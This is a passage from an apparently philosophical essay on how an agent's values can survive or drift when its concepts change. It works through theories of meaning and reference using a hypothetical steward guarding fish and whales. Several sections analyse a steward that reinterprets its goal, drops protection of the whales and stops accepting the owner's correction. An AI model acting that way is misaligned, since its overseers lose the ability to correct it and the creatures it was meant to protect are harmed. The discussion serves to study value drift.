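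To test the program, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random on a plane, made a copy with each point shifted slightly, and checked whether the program could recover the original pairs. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of settings. With a noise level of 0.3%, the program matched every item correctly in fewer than half of the trials with three items, in 74% with five and in 92% with fifteen. Larger systems were easier to match because each item had more relations to distinguish it. The program usually found either all the pairs or none.

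The program answers Fodor's dilemma without counting shared beliefs or assuming that any concept in one mind has the same content as a concept in the other. Goldstone and Rogosky replace identity of concepts with *correspondence*, which is weaker than identity and stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may be similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because John has another concept that fits Joan's better.

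There is some reason not to trust the program with an important value. At a noise level of 0.6%, it matched all fifteen items in only 17% of the trials. That is far better than chance, which is less than one in a trillion, but 0.6% is a small amount of disagreement between two minds. The program also assumes that the distances in both tables are on the same scale. And some systems are too symmetrical for any method of this kind. If three concepts are all equally far from one another, we can't use the distances to work out which is which.

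The more serious limitation, which Goldstone and Rogosky state themselves, is that the program doesn't connect any concept to the outside world. It could help the steward identify the successor of "fish" among its new concepts, since the successor should be related to *net*, *boat* and *seaweed* roughly as the old concept was. But the new "fish" might well have those relations under both A and B. Correspondences in the program settle at either full strength or zero, so both successors would count as full matches regardless of the 20 whales.

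Outside evidence greatly improves the results. In one set of trials with fifteen items, the program got 31% of the matches right by itself. Goldstone and Rogosky then gave it one correct match at the start. Fixing that match alone would have raised accuracy to at most 35.6%, but accuracy rose much further because the certain match helped to settle neighbouring ones. Relations and outside evidence together also did better than either alone, even with the total weight held constant. For the steward, a single animal that the owner had once pointed to and called a fish could help as much as a great deal of reflection on how "fish" relates to "net".

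### "Know", "glass", "can" and "atomism"

Most of this evidence comes from small artificial systems, but computational linguists can look for the same instability in models built from real text. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) did so in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. Distributional semantics, the approach on which large language models build, represents a word by the words that occur near it. The simplest version counts how often each one does. In the paper's toy example, "dog" occurs near "paws", "bark" and "wing" 50, 77 and 3 times, "cat" 48, 4 and 2 times, and "bird" 0, 10 and 47 times. We can then compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists of counts, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the words share no neighbours. The cosine is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

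Such a model is holistic, because each word's meaning consists of its relations to other words. But its dimensions are counts, which have no meanings that we must distinguish from the meanings in the space. Grindrod and colleagues think this removes the problem of choosing semantic dimensions. They treat the number of dimensions, which someone still has to choose, as a technical setting that can be adjusted by testing the model's performance.

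They also distinguish two kinds of instability. *Absolute* instability is variation in a word's position in the space, and *differential* instability is variation in the distances between words. They argue that only differential instability matters, because rotating the whole space moves every word without changing the relations between them. In practice they track a word's meaning through the list of its nearest neighbours, which one can compare even across spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Other researchers have used such lists to trace historical changes, such as that of "awful" from *awe-inspiring* to *very bad*.

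For their first experiment, they built a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but uses only 5,317 different words. They counted each word's neighbours within ten words on either side. Then they added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which is just under 1,500 words long, and rebuilt the model.

"Know" occurs 1,405 times in Stein and three times in Hemingway. Its nine nearest neighbours stayed the same and in the same order, beginning with "understand", "it" and "see". Their similarities to "know" all changed, but only in the third decimal place or beyond. "Glass" occurs only twice in Stein and five times in Hemingway, whose story takes place in a café. All nine of its nearest neighbours were replaced, and the nearest three went from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

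The second experiment was much larger. Grindrod and colleagues trained Word2vec, a small neural network that learns to predict a missing word from the words around it, on 372,194 Wikipedia articles containing about 143 million words. They trained a second model on the same articles plus the whole *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which added about 21 million words, or 15%.

| Word | What the addition did to its use | Effect on its nearest neighbours |
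|---|---|---|
| "know" | 3 uses added to 1,405 | Same nine, in the same order |
| "glass" | 5 uses added to 2 | All nine replaced |
| "can" | Common in both collections | Same ten, with the last two swapped |
| "atomism" | 662 uses added to 9 | Three of ten replaced, the rest reordered |

Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word's stability is roughly proportional to how often and how consistently people use it. New text can shift a rare word without disturbing the rest of the language. As a collection of text grows, even rare words become harder to shift because the words around them have become stable. They consider the remaining instability a merit because it lets a model reflect small changes in meaning.

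They acknowledge several limits. Novels aren't typical of ordinary language, and the simple model can't distinguish between senses of a word, such as "glass" in "a drinking glass" and "a pane of glass". The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because the Encyclopedia was a far larger addition than the short story. Word2vec starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same text gives different results, which may explain some of the changes around "atomism". They set aside whether patterns of use determine meanings or only reflect them. They also consider only communication and leave open whether instability causes trouble elsewhere.

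One might also question their use of the distinction between absolute and differential change. The cosine between "know" and "understand" is already a relation between words, so its change from 0.95231 to 0.95284 is a tiny differential change, while the order of the neighbours stayed exactly the same. This doesn't harm their case for communication, but it does mean that the stability they found depends partly on using a measure too coarse to register small changes.

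Their results help holists who want to explain how people understand one another, but they apply less well to the steward. In both experiments the new text was added to the old, so a frequent word had many old uses to keep its position stable. A steward that changes its theory stops saying some of the old things. If it adopts successor A, ten years of logbooks that call whales fish will keep the neighbours of "fish" steady in a model built from its writings, even though the steward no longer sends out patrols to guard the whales.

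Small differences between near neighbours can also matter a great deal in practice. One of the closest words to "can" in the Wikipedia model was "must", with a similarity of 0.89. If an owner writes that the steward can close the shipping lane, changing "can" to "must" turns the permission into an order.

Grindrod and colleagues offer two answers to the question of how similar two meanings must be. One is that there is no threshold, because communication succeeds to different degrees and people only speak of failure when they notice it. Suppose you ask whether I like peas, I say yes, and you serve marrowfat peas, which I don't like. We had understood "peas" differently all along, but only noticed at dinner. The other answer is that a threshold may exist, but we would have to find it by observing when people complain. Both answers are sensible for conversation, where people usually notice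 a misunderstanding and can correct it. But a misunderstanding between the steward and the owner could go unnoticed for years, because the owner may not visit the bay in that time and the whales can't complain.

### When closeness limits what can be lost

Similarity could still be a safeguard if a high score guaranteed that few animals had gained or lost protection. The steward's original calculation shows what would have to change to provide that guarantee.

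The measure would have to hold the facts fixed. B scored only 0.90 because the table compared what the steward used to believe about the animals with what it believes now. Suppose we describe both the old and new sets using what the steward now knows. If the old word covered all 100 animals, then 80% of them always had gills, 20% had warm blood and 20% were whales. B matches these figures exactly and scores 1. A differs by 0.2 on three of the four features and scores 0.85. The scores now agree with the number of animals that each successor keeps, but they depend on which animals we say the old word covered. If it covered only the 80 with gills, A scores 1 and B scores 0.85. This measure of similarity therefore can't replace a view about what the old concept referred to, because we need such a view to calculate the scores.

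The feature list must also include features whose proportions change when the new meaning leaves animals out. Suppose the steward begins to count as fish only the animals in the northern half of the bay, where 40 of the 80 with gills and 10 of the 20 whales live. The proportions of gills, warm blood and whales stay the same, so the new meaning scores a perfect 1 even though it excludes 50 animals. Adding the feature "lives in the north" would reveal the change, because it is true of half the old set and all of the new one.

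Averaging would then hide most of what we had caught, since a difference of 0.5 on one feature in five still gives a score of 0.90. The largest difference on any feature is a better measure, because adding features to the list cannot reduce it. If the facts are fixed and the list includes every possible way of dividing up the animals, the largest difference equals the share of the larger set that is missing from the other. For A it is 0.2, from the feature "is a whale". So if the largest difference is at most 0.05, at least 95% of the larger set belongs to both.

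A list that complete amounts to checking the animals one by one, and the guarantee holds because we are now comparing extensions rather than roles. With a shorter list, the guarantee covers only the groups that the list can distinguish. The steward should include every group whose loss the owner might mind and, as with a core, settle the list in advance.

A concept's role, in the original sense, is its whole pattern of inferences. Similarity between the old and new roles limits the loss only if small changes of role never produce large changes in what the concept covers. But they can on Jackman's account of reference, where a steward close enough to the balance point can gain or lose 20 animals through an arbitrarily small change of role.

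Repeated changes also add up. If the steward drops one animal at each revision, it will go from 100 animals to 50 in fifty revisions, even though each version keeps at least 98% of the animals in the previous one. A threshold protects against this drift only if the steward compares each new concept with the original.

Finally, the guarantee limits how many animals the steward loses, but the owner may value some more than others. A successor that leaves out two animals in 100 passes a 95% test. If those two are the only breeding females of their species, the steward should give them much more weight than the others before measuring.

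## Checking whether the concept still refers to the same things

If comparing extensions is what protects the animals, perhaps we can ignore roles altogether. To test by reference, we compare what the old concept referred to with what its successor refers to. If they refer to the same things, the value has survived, however much the agent's inferences have changed.

This check works well in easy cases, such as the café's biscuits and the table salt. The whale case is harder, because we need a theory of reference to say which animals the steward's old concept covered.

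### Baptisms and samples

Saul Kripke's theory starts with names. Someone names a thing, in what Kripke calls a baptism, and other people learn the name from that person. When we say "Nixon", we refer to the man at the start of that chain, even if much of what we believe about him is false. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, stresses that Kripke's chain involves intentions as well as causes, since each person who learns the name must intend to use it for whatever their teacher used it for.

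Putnam applied a similar idea to substances. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth would have had the same beliefs about what they both called "water". Putnam thought they still referred to different liquids, because each had come across a different one.

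If he is right, a change of theory can leave a value untouched. Villagers who wanted clean water in 1700 wanted clean H2O, and they went on wanting it when chemists stopped regarding water as an element. (Whether "good" works like "water" is another matter, which philosophers discuss through a moral version of Twin Earth.)

Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, points out that on externalist theories even a large change in people's attitudes to a word may not change its meaning. This is a problem for philosophers who want to improve our concepts. Koch answers that a community can still shift a word's reference over a long period, though no individual can do so at will. This limit on individuals helps someone who wants to preserve a value.

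### What the owner pointed at

Suppose the owner once took the steward out in a boat, pointed at random to ten of the 100 animals and said, "Those are fish. Protect them and all the others of their kind." The ten would include at least one whale about 90% of the time, and two on average.

Under Putnam's rule, a liquid counts as water if it is the same liquid as *most* of what speakers have called "water". If eight of the owner's ten samples had gills, it seems that "fish" referred to the animals with gills and that the two whales were included by mistake. In that case A preserves the value. But Putnam took "jade" to cover both of the minerals people had called by that name, even though their compositions differ. If "fish" was like "jade", it covered the whales, and B preserves the value. The samples don't show whether "fish" was more like "water" or "jade".

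They also don't show what "their kind" meant. In *Genes*, Kitcher (1982) notes that anyone who points to a tiger and names its kind is also pointing to a quadruped, a carnivore, a mammal and a vertebrate. He thinks the namer's dispositions pick out the right kind, since someone naming tigers would refuse to call a horse a tiger. The owner would have refused to call a seagull a fish, so the kind wasn't *vertebrate*. But to choose between *animal with gills* and *large swimmer of this bay*, we would have to know whether the owner would have refused to call an air-breathing swimmer a fish, which was our original question.

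The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this problem has pushed causal theories towards molecularism, because some beliefs about the kind must help determine what the samples are samples of. This weakens the claim that the reference test is independent of the agent's inferences.

Other causal theories look at what makes a thinker apply the concept now, not at how the concept began. The simplest version would make mistakes impossible. Whales caused the steward to think "fish" as reliably as tuna did, so "fish" would have meant *animal with gills or whale*. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Some reply that only applications under good conditions count, and others that only those made while learning the concept do. Fodor replies that applying "fish" to whales is an error if whales cause "fish" thoughts only because animals with gills do, and not the other way round.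 The Encyclopedia reports no consensus on any of these replies. What the first reply implies about the steward depends on whether "good conditions" means a clear view from the boat, where it called whales fish, or a dissection, after which it might not have.

A name's reference can also change as the name passes along a chain of speakers. In an example from Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. He meant to use it as others did, but it now names the island. A steward that misheard the owner's instruction could likewise change what its value is about without any change of theory.

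Kitcher thinks that a scientist who uses a word may intend to refer to what others refer to, to a natural kind, or to whatever fits a description the scientist can give. These intentions can conflict, and which one determines the reference can vary by occasion, so the same person can use the same word to refer to different things. If the steward wrote "fish take oxygen from the water" in its log, it probably meant a natural kind, and the sentence was about the 80. If it wrote "counted 100 fish from the tower", it meant the big shapes it could see. On this view, we should ask what "fish" referred to when the steward undertook to protect fish, rather than what it referred to in general.

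### Whatever best fits the theory

We could also start from what the steward believed. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) gives a general method for defining the terms a new theory introduces. A later paper, *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates it with a detective who tells a story about three unknown people, X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

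A theory likewise describes roles for things to fill. Write the theory as one long sentence T, and replace each new term with a variable, leaving the words that people already understood. Then

the terms t₁, ..., tₙ name the one list of things x₁, ..., xₙ for which T(x₁, ..., xₙ) is true.

If no list of things makes T true, the terms name nothing. Lewis thinks they also name nothing if several lists make T true, because scientists hope for a unique fit and can reasonably call a theory without one a failure. A theory that makes more claims is less likely to fit several lists but more likely to fit none. The steward faced the same trade-off when choosing a core.

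No set of animals fits everything the steward believed about fish, so by the strict rule "fish" named nothing and the steward had been protecting nothing. But Lewis lets a term name whatever comes nearest to fitting the theory, if it comes near enough. The 80 fit if we give up the claim that *all* the large swimmers are fish, and the 100 fit if we give up the claim that all fish have gills and cold blood. If one correction is clearly smaller, "fish" named the set that fits after that correction, though we need some way to compare their sizes, as we did with Jackman's weights. If neither is smaller, the two sets fit equally well, and if Lewis's rule about multiple fits applies here too, "fish" again named nothing. That is hard to accept, because 80 of the animals are fish on either reading.

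Ties like this may be rare. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees that nothing seems to decide which assumptions belong to a term's definition, but argues that this doesn't normally make its reference indeterminate. As long as people knew of no large swimmer in the bay without gills, nobody needed a more precise definition.

Lewis also asks what happens when scientists revise the theory, and he leaves open whether to define a term by the current version or the original. If we use the current version, the term's meaning changes with every revision. Lewis finds it odd to call something a change of meaning when nobody notices it and it never gets in the way of communication. If we use the original version, a historian may know more about what "electron" means than a physicist does.

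Which theory defines a term matters more for values than for electrons. If the current theory defines "fish", the steward may change its goal whenever it revises its beliefs about fish. If the original theory defines the word, the goal can stay the same, but the steward may have to search old records to find out what that goal is.

### One word for two quantities

Hartry Field's 1973 paper on theory change suggests a better treatment of ties. His example is "mass" as Newton's followers used it. Physicists after Einstein recognise two quantities that it might have referred to. A body's rest mass, *m*, is the same however fast it moves. Its relativistic mass, *M*, grows with its speed *v* according to

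*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Newtonians held two beliefs about mass, and no single quantity satisfies both.

| Newtonian belief | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| A body's mass is the same for every observer | True | False |

Field argues that nothing about the Newtonians' use of the word makes one quantity its referent rather than the other. He concludes, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, that "mass" partially referred to both. Thomas Kuhn instead thought that "mass" referred to one thing for Newton and another for Einstein, a view that Norton's *Meaning spaces* discusses as a case of unstable reference. On Field's account, the word was indeterminate between two things and later physicists made it more precise. In a 1948 letter quoted in Petkov's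 *On Relativistic Mass*, Einstein recommended speaking only of rest mass, but we can't infer from such a late recommendation what Newton had been referring to.

Suppose a carrier has a rule, written in Newton's time, that the mass of every parcel must stay below 1.1 kg. A parcel with a rest mass of 1 kg now travels at 0.6 of the speed of light, so its relativistic mass is 1 / √(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 kg. The parcel obeys the rule if "mass" means rest mass but breaks it if "mass" means relativistic mass. Below about 0.42 of the speed of light, it would obey the rule on either reading. At 11 kilometres per second, roughly the speed a rocket needs to escape the Earth, the two masses differ by less than one part in a billion. People could therefore have used the rule for centuries before anybody discovered that it was ambiguous.

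Field counts a statement as true if it is true on every reading, false if it is false on every reading, and otherwise neither. Similarly, we can say that a want is definitely satisfied if it is satisfied on every reading. A careful carrier could then satisfy the rule on both readings by keeping the *relativistic* mass below 1.1 kg, because the rest mass is never greater. This wouldn't work if the rule demanded a mass of exactly 1 kg, because no parcel moving at 0.6 times the speed of light could have that mass on both readings.

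If "fish" partially referred to the 80 and partially to the 100, protecting all 100 definitely satisfies the steward's old value, while protecting just the 80 satisfies it on only one reading. So the steward has a reason to keep guarding the whales, at least as long as this takes nothing away from the others. When money for a speed limit has to come out of the budget for oxygen pumps, Field's account doesn't help the steward choose.

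### Wanting something that doesn't exist

Unlike "mass", which had two candidate referents, "phlogiston" seems to have none. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang presents Kitcher's case against the theory as relying on weighing what goes into a fire and what comes out. Burning materials take in oxygen and don't give off anything like phlogiston. Lewis also uses "phlogiston" as his example of a term that names nothing.

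Joseph Priestley made oxygen in 1774 and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. In a 1978 paper, Kitcher argued that some of Priestley's uses of this phrase referred to oxygen and others to nothing. He thinks the correct hypothesis about what speakers refer to is the one that best explains why they said what they did. When Priestley described how it felt to breathe the gas, the best explanation mentions the oxygen he had breathed. When he meant whatever is left after removing phlogiston from air, no real substance fits that description.

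The same is true of wants. A hospital warden in 1780 might have seen a mouse thrive in a jar of Priestley's gas and wanted some for the patients. This warden would want oxygen, and could keep the goal after giving up the phlogiston theory. A colleague who wanted to draw the phlogiston out of the wards would be trying to remove something that doesn't exist, and would have to go back to the reason for the goal, which was presumably to help the patients breathe easily.

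Critics doubt that we can sort Priestley's uses neatly, since he believed that the gas in his jar was air without phlogiston and could have intended both at once. The first warden could also have intended both.

Philosophers disagree about whether "phlogiston" failed to refer. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that phlogiston theory got some of the causal structure of the world right and that we can regard some of its central terms as referring. On a purely causal theory of reference, "phlogiston" might even refer to oxygen, because oxygen was involved in the fires that people were trying to explain. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, describes the dilemma that causal theories make reference too easy and descriptive theories can't explain how a term keeps its reference when scientists replace the description.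 Hao combines the two, and Cummiskey, in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argues that only a combination can account for terms that fail to refer. A test for values needs some such combination, because almost any want would survive on a purely causal theory. For example, a want to rid the wards of phlogiston would survive as a want to rid them of oxygen.

### Two factors and what holds them together

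The people on Earth and Twin Earth both go to the tap when they are thirsty. We explain this by the role that "water" has in their thinking, which is the same for both. But their beliefs about what they call "water" are true under different conditions, because the two groups refer to different liquids. Block and Field therefore divide meaning into two factors. Role, which Field defined by conditional probabilities, explains behaviour, and reference determines the conditions under which a belief is true. Role likewise explains what an agent does about a want, and reference determines what would satisfy it.

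In their 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore ask what connects the two factors. If the factors are independent, there could be a sentence that people use in inference just like a sentence of arithmetic but that is true if and only if water is wet. Nobody thinks there could be such a sentence, so a two-factor theory ought to explain why not.

Block had already argued that a term's role determines what *kind* of reference it has. Part of the role of names is that we use them intending to follow other people's usage, and if we didn't, Kripke's theory wouldn't be true of them. Peacocke's rule and Lewis's method tie role and reference together more tightly. Under Peacocke's rule, a concept refers to whatever makes its basic inferences correct. Harman avoids the question of how the two are connected by having only one factor, a role that extends into the world and includes the things the thinker deals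 with.

These replies rule out the arithmetical sentence about water. But they can't require each role to have exactly one referent, because in the Twin Earth story one role inside the head goes with two liquids. So even if role and reference constrain each other, they can fail to match to some extent, and an agent can then act on a want in ways that don't serve what the want refers to.

### When other people fix the content

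Tyler Burge (1979) described a man who has arthritis and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge thinks the man had the ordinary concept of arthritis all along and held a false belief about it. If his community had also used the word for pains in the thigh, he would have had a different concept and a true belief, even if everything that happened inside his body had been the same.

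If the steward was like this patient and deferred to zoologists, "fish" never covered the whales, and the steward is right that it corrected a mistake by adopting A. But an agent that defers in this way also lets other people change what its goal requires. In 2006, astronomers voted to stop counting Pluto as a planet. Anyone who wanted spacecraft to visit every planet, and who took "planet" to mean whatever astronomers meant, then no longer needed one to visit Pluto, although Pluto itself had not changed. Kitcher gives an older example, in which the extension of "planet" changed when the followers of Copernicus began to count the Earth as one.

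For Brandom, content depends on which inferences are *correct*, and a community's usual practice may be incorrect. When the steward calls something a fish, it takes on commitments that other people can hold it to, including some it hasn't noticed. Brandom explains reference by the way we report one another's commitments. If the owner considers the whales fish, the owner can say *of the whales* that the steward promised to protect them, although the steward wouldn't describe its promise that way. The shipping company, which doesn't consider them fish, can deny this. Brandom accepts that each speaks from their own point of view and that no point of view is neutral. His account explains well what the owner and the company are arguing about, but it doesn't give the steward a way to find out who is right without joining the argument.

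### Credit scores and language models

Philosophers have asked whether theories of this kind apply to AI systems. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a bank customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her the network's calculations, but they don't explain this. The network's training history is more relevant. Its designers adjusted it until its scores matched those human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other data, the same program might have learned to estimate people's politics. Cappelen and Dever think externalist theories, which let meaning depend on facts outside the speaker's mind, are right for such systems, but that philosophers must first rid these theories of assumptions that suit only human beings.

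One such assumption is Kripke's requirement that speakers intend to follow earlier usage, which has become the central issue for language models because they learn from text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) suggest that models may not need this intention, because the words in their training text already have histories that connect them to things. In their example, a man named Luke can use the name "Peano" to refer to the mathematician even though the only sentence he has read about Peano is false. Ostertag replies that a word's history doesn't even explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, since oxygen has been present wherever water was. This is Kitcher's problem about tigers again, and Ostertag doubts that we can solve it without bringing back beliefs and intentions.

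Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, is more optimistic. He argues that a model can inherit reference from its training data, at least for names and for words that we tie to standard samples, even if it has no mental states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no meaning, however useful we find them, if it lacks the intentions that determine what a speaker's words mean. For example, a person who says that a bat is stuck in the window may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and their intention determines which. They add that deferring to the community doesn't remove the need for intentions, because "boot" means one thing to Canadians and can mean another to British drivers, so a speaker has to intend to follow one convention or the other.

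If Koch is right, a model's word "fish" can refer to the same animals as ours no matter how the model treats them. This would be a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a value by what it refers to, and it also arises for agents that do have intentions.

### Same animals, different patrols

Suppose the owner's instruction fixed the reference of "fish" as all 100 animals, and the steward still intends to use the word as the owner did. The steward then reads a zoology book, concludes that the whales aren't fish and stops guarding them, and ships start running into them. The value still passes the test, because the concept refers to the same animals as before. On this account, the steward still wants all 100 protected and merely has a false belief about the 20 whales.

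| "Fish" referred to | "Fish" now refers to | Patrols now guard | Result of the reference test | Are the whales safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | All 100 | The 80 | Value kept | No |
| All 100 | The 80 | The 80 | Value drifted | No |
| All 100 | The 80 | All 100, out of habit | Value drifted | Yes |
| The 80 | The 80 | All 100, by mistake | Value kept | Yes |

The test gives different results in the first two rows, but the whales are equally badly off in both. In the last two rows the whales are safe, though the value has drifted in one of them. Reference determines what would satisfy the steward's want, but the steward's actions depend on which animals it *takes* to be fish, and that is a matter of conceptual role.

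The first two rows do differ, because the owner can correct the first steward but not the second. If the owner tells the first steward, "I meant the whales too", it will send the boats back out, since it wants to protect whatever the owner meant. The second steward may agree that the owner meant the whales and still reply that it wants to protect animals with gills. This difference is important, but it is itself a difference in role, because it consists in what each steward would infer and do on hearing the owner's words.

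A concept could in principle keep its reference but stop affecting conduct. A steward might defer to the owner about which animals are fish, identify all 100 correctly, and no longer do anything for them. Its concept would have the right extension, but we would hardly say that it still valued the fish. Harman made a similar point about danger.

So the owner has to check the patrols as well as what "fish" refers to, and find out whether the steward would still accept correction. A steward that now trusts its zoology book more than the owner's word may go on using "fish" to refer to all 100 animals for some time, but the owner will no longer be able to bring back the boats by telling it what "fish" meant.

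## Testing evaluative concepts such as "good" and "ought"

The steward's difficulties so far have come from the word "fish", which the owner could have avoided by writing "Do what is best". News about whales changes what the steward believes about the animals, but it is hard to see how it could change what the steward means by "best".

The identical-role test would find a change even here. Before the discovery, the steward would have inferred from "we ought to keep the big animals alive" that it ought to keep the water oxygenated for all of them. Now it makes an exception for the whales. So if evaluative concepts survive a change of theory better than descriptive ones do, this must be because only a core part of their role fixes their meaning. Their connection with action is an obvious candidate for that core.

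### From a judgement to an intention

Ralph Wedgwood proposed a core of this kind in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001). He argues that a moral term's role in practical reasoning is enough both to distinguish its meaning from that of other terms and to determine which property or relation it stands for. Sinclair explains the proposal in detail before criticising it in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts* (2017).

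Wedgwood starts with the concept of one action's being, all things considered, a better thing for me to do at some time than another. He thinks a single basic rule governs it:

accepting that x is a better thing for me to do than y commits me to intending to do x rather than y, if I do either.

"Commits" means that if the judgement is rational, so is the intention, at least when the question of what to intend arises. A steward that judged it better to buy oxygen pumps than to enforce a speed limit, but intended to enforce the speed limit, would break the rule. To have the concept, the steward must be disposed to follow the rule without deriving it from some other justification.

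The rule doesn't mention gills, whales or anything else zoologists might revise. When the steward thought all 100 animals needed oxygen from the water, it judged the pumps better and intended to buy them. If it now judges the speed limit better, because whales breathe air and ships hit them, it will intend to enforce the limit. Its judgement will have changed, but it will have followed the same rule both times.

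Wedgwood derives the concept's reference from the rule by adapting Peacocke's idea that a concept refers to whatever makes its basic inferences correct. Intentions can't be true, but Wedgwood holds that they can be correct or mistaken, so he looks for a relation that makes the rule both valid and complete. The rule is valid if the intention is the uniquely correct one whenever the judgement is correct, and complete if the intention is correct only when the judgement is. The relation that meets both conditions holds exactly when it is correct for the person to prefer x to y and a mistake to prefer y to x. According to Wedgwood, this is the relation of being a better thing to do. If the rule fixes the reference and the news about whales doesn't change the rule, the reference doesn't change either.

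Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, reply that Wedgwood's rule isn't enough to make judgements about what is better refer to a real relation between actions. The rule covers only what follows from such a judgement, not what leads to it. A steward that tossed a coin to decide which option is "better" and then always formed the matching intention would follow the rule perfectly, but it would be odd to say that its judgements are about a real relation, since they don't respond to one.

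Wedgwood thinks independent arguments show that moral concepts refer to something, so the rule only has to determine what they refer to. Sinclair answers with a dilemma. If the rule alone determines the reference, we have no reason to assign a property in the world to a concept that people can master without being sensitive to the world. If something else helps determine it, two concepts could have exactly the same rule and require the same abilities to master, even though only one refers to such a property. Sinclair compares moral concepts to "not", which also gets its meaning from its role in the head and needn't be regarded as naming a thing in the world. He concludes that conceptual role semantics supports non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are motivating states rather like desires, not beliefs about a moral reality.

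Both sides can agree that the concept "better" survives the discovery that whales are mammals. The trouble is that its core would also stay the same if a careful steward started making decisions by tossing coins, even though the owner would be right to dismiss the steward.

The practical role may also not be part of what these words mean. Someone who says "I ought to eat more iron" reveals that they are motivated to do so. Väyrynen asks whether this comes from the meaning of "ought" or from pragmatics, that is, from what people convey by using the word. Philosophers have usually assumed that it comes from the meaning. If it comes from pragmatics, "ought" could keep its meaning for a steward that no longer cared what it ought to do.

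### Defining the moral words together

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, count much more than the connection with action. They think moral words get their meanings from their places in "folk morality", the theory that ordinary people implicitly hold about right and wrong. It has three kinds of clauses:

- Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral ones. Inflicting suffering is bad, for example.
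- Internal role clauses connect moral descriptions with one another, as in the claim that what is best is always permissible.
- Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. People who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

Jackson and Pettit define the moral words by Lewis's method. If T is folk morality with variables in place of its moral terms, then

y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, ..., xₙ such that T(x₁, ..., xₙ) is true and y has xᵢ,

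where xᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness". The definitions of "good", "wrong" and the rest differ only in which variable they pick out.

This brings holism back, although only within ethics. If people dropped the clause that what is best is always permissible, the definition of "wrong" would change as well, because it also contains the whole of T. The meaning of "lighthouse" would not change, since T uses non-moral words with the meanings they already have. But the input clauses contain some of those non-moral words, so a change in what they mean also changes what the moral words mean. If "suffering" changes its meaning, so does "bad". If the steward's input clauses included the claim that harming fish is bad, all the difficulties with the whales would return.

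Jackson and Pettit defend their view by pointing to how people argue about ethics. Utilitarianism holds that we ought to do whatever produces the most happiness. Critics object that it would sometimes have us punish the innocent, that it demands too much, and that nobody could live by it. The first objection is to what the theory implies about input clauses, the second about internal role clauses, and the third about output clauses. If utilitarians could answer all three, there would be nothing left to argue about, as we would expect if the clauses give the words their meaning.

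However, Jackson and Pettit don't want "right" to change its meaning every time people revise their moral views, so they define it by *mature* folk morality, the theory people would converge on after rejecting attitudes they shouldn't have had and removing inconsistencies. Lewis left open which version of a theory should define its terms, and Jackson and Pettit in effect choose the final version. If there is a final version, two people who now disagree about punishing the innocent can mean the same by "wrong", because the same future theory defines the word for both of them. The disadvantage is that neither of them can consult that theory now.

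This kind of stability requires convergence. Jackson and Pettit point out that people who write books on ethics must think they have some chance of convincing their readers. That is evidence that philosophers hope for agreement, but much weaker evidence that everyone would end up agreeing. Jackson and Pettit admit that the hope may be vain, and that we may be left with several consistent theories that are similar but not the same. Some moral disagreements, though not all, would then be merely verbal. Also, if what a thinker would finally accept depends on the order in which it learns things, the news about whales could lead the steward to a different mature theory, and so change what it means by "right".

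Some people object that the meaning of "impermissible" obviously stays fixed while we argue about whether killing is always impermissible except in self-defence. Jackson and Pettit ask what could fix the meaning if these clauses don't. They add that people can disagree about which substances are poisonous only because they agree on what it takes to be poisonous. But people who argue about killing seem to disagree about what it takes for an act to be impermissible. If these people still mean the same thing, it must be because they would come to agree about this, so Jackson and Pettit's reply also relies on convergence.

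If no properties exactly fit mature folk morality, Jackson and Pettit recommend relaxing its clauses a little. When physicists found that atoms could be split, they gave up the claim that atoms were unsplittable, but still believed that atoms existed. This was sensible, and it mattered little which claim about atoms they gave up, but in ethics the choice of clause can matter a great deal. A steward that relaxes the clause about suffering will treat both the whales and the owner differently from one that relaxes the clause about keeping promises.

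### Moral Twin Earth

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment in which two communities' moral words have the same practical role, but different properties cause people to use them. Their targets included the Cornell realists, who think that moral words, like "water", refer to whatever causes people to use them as they do.

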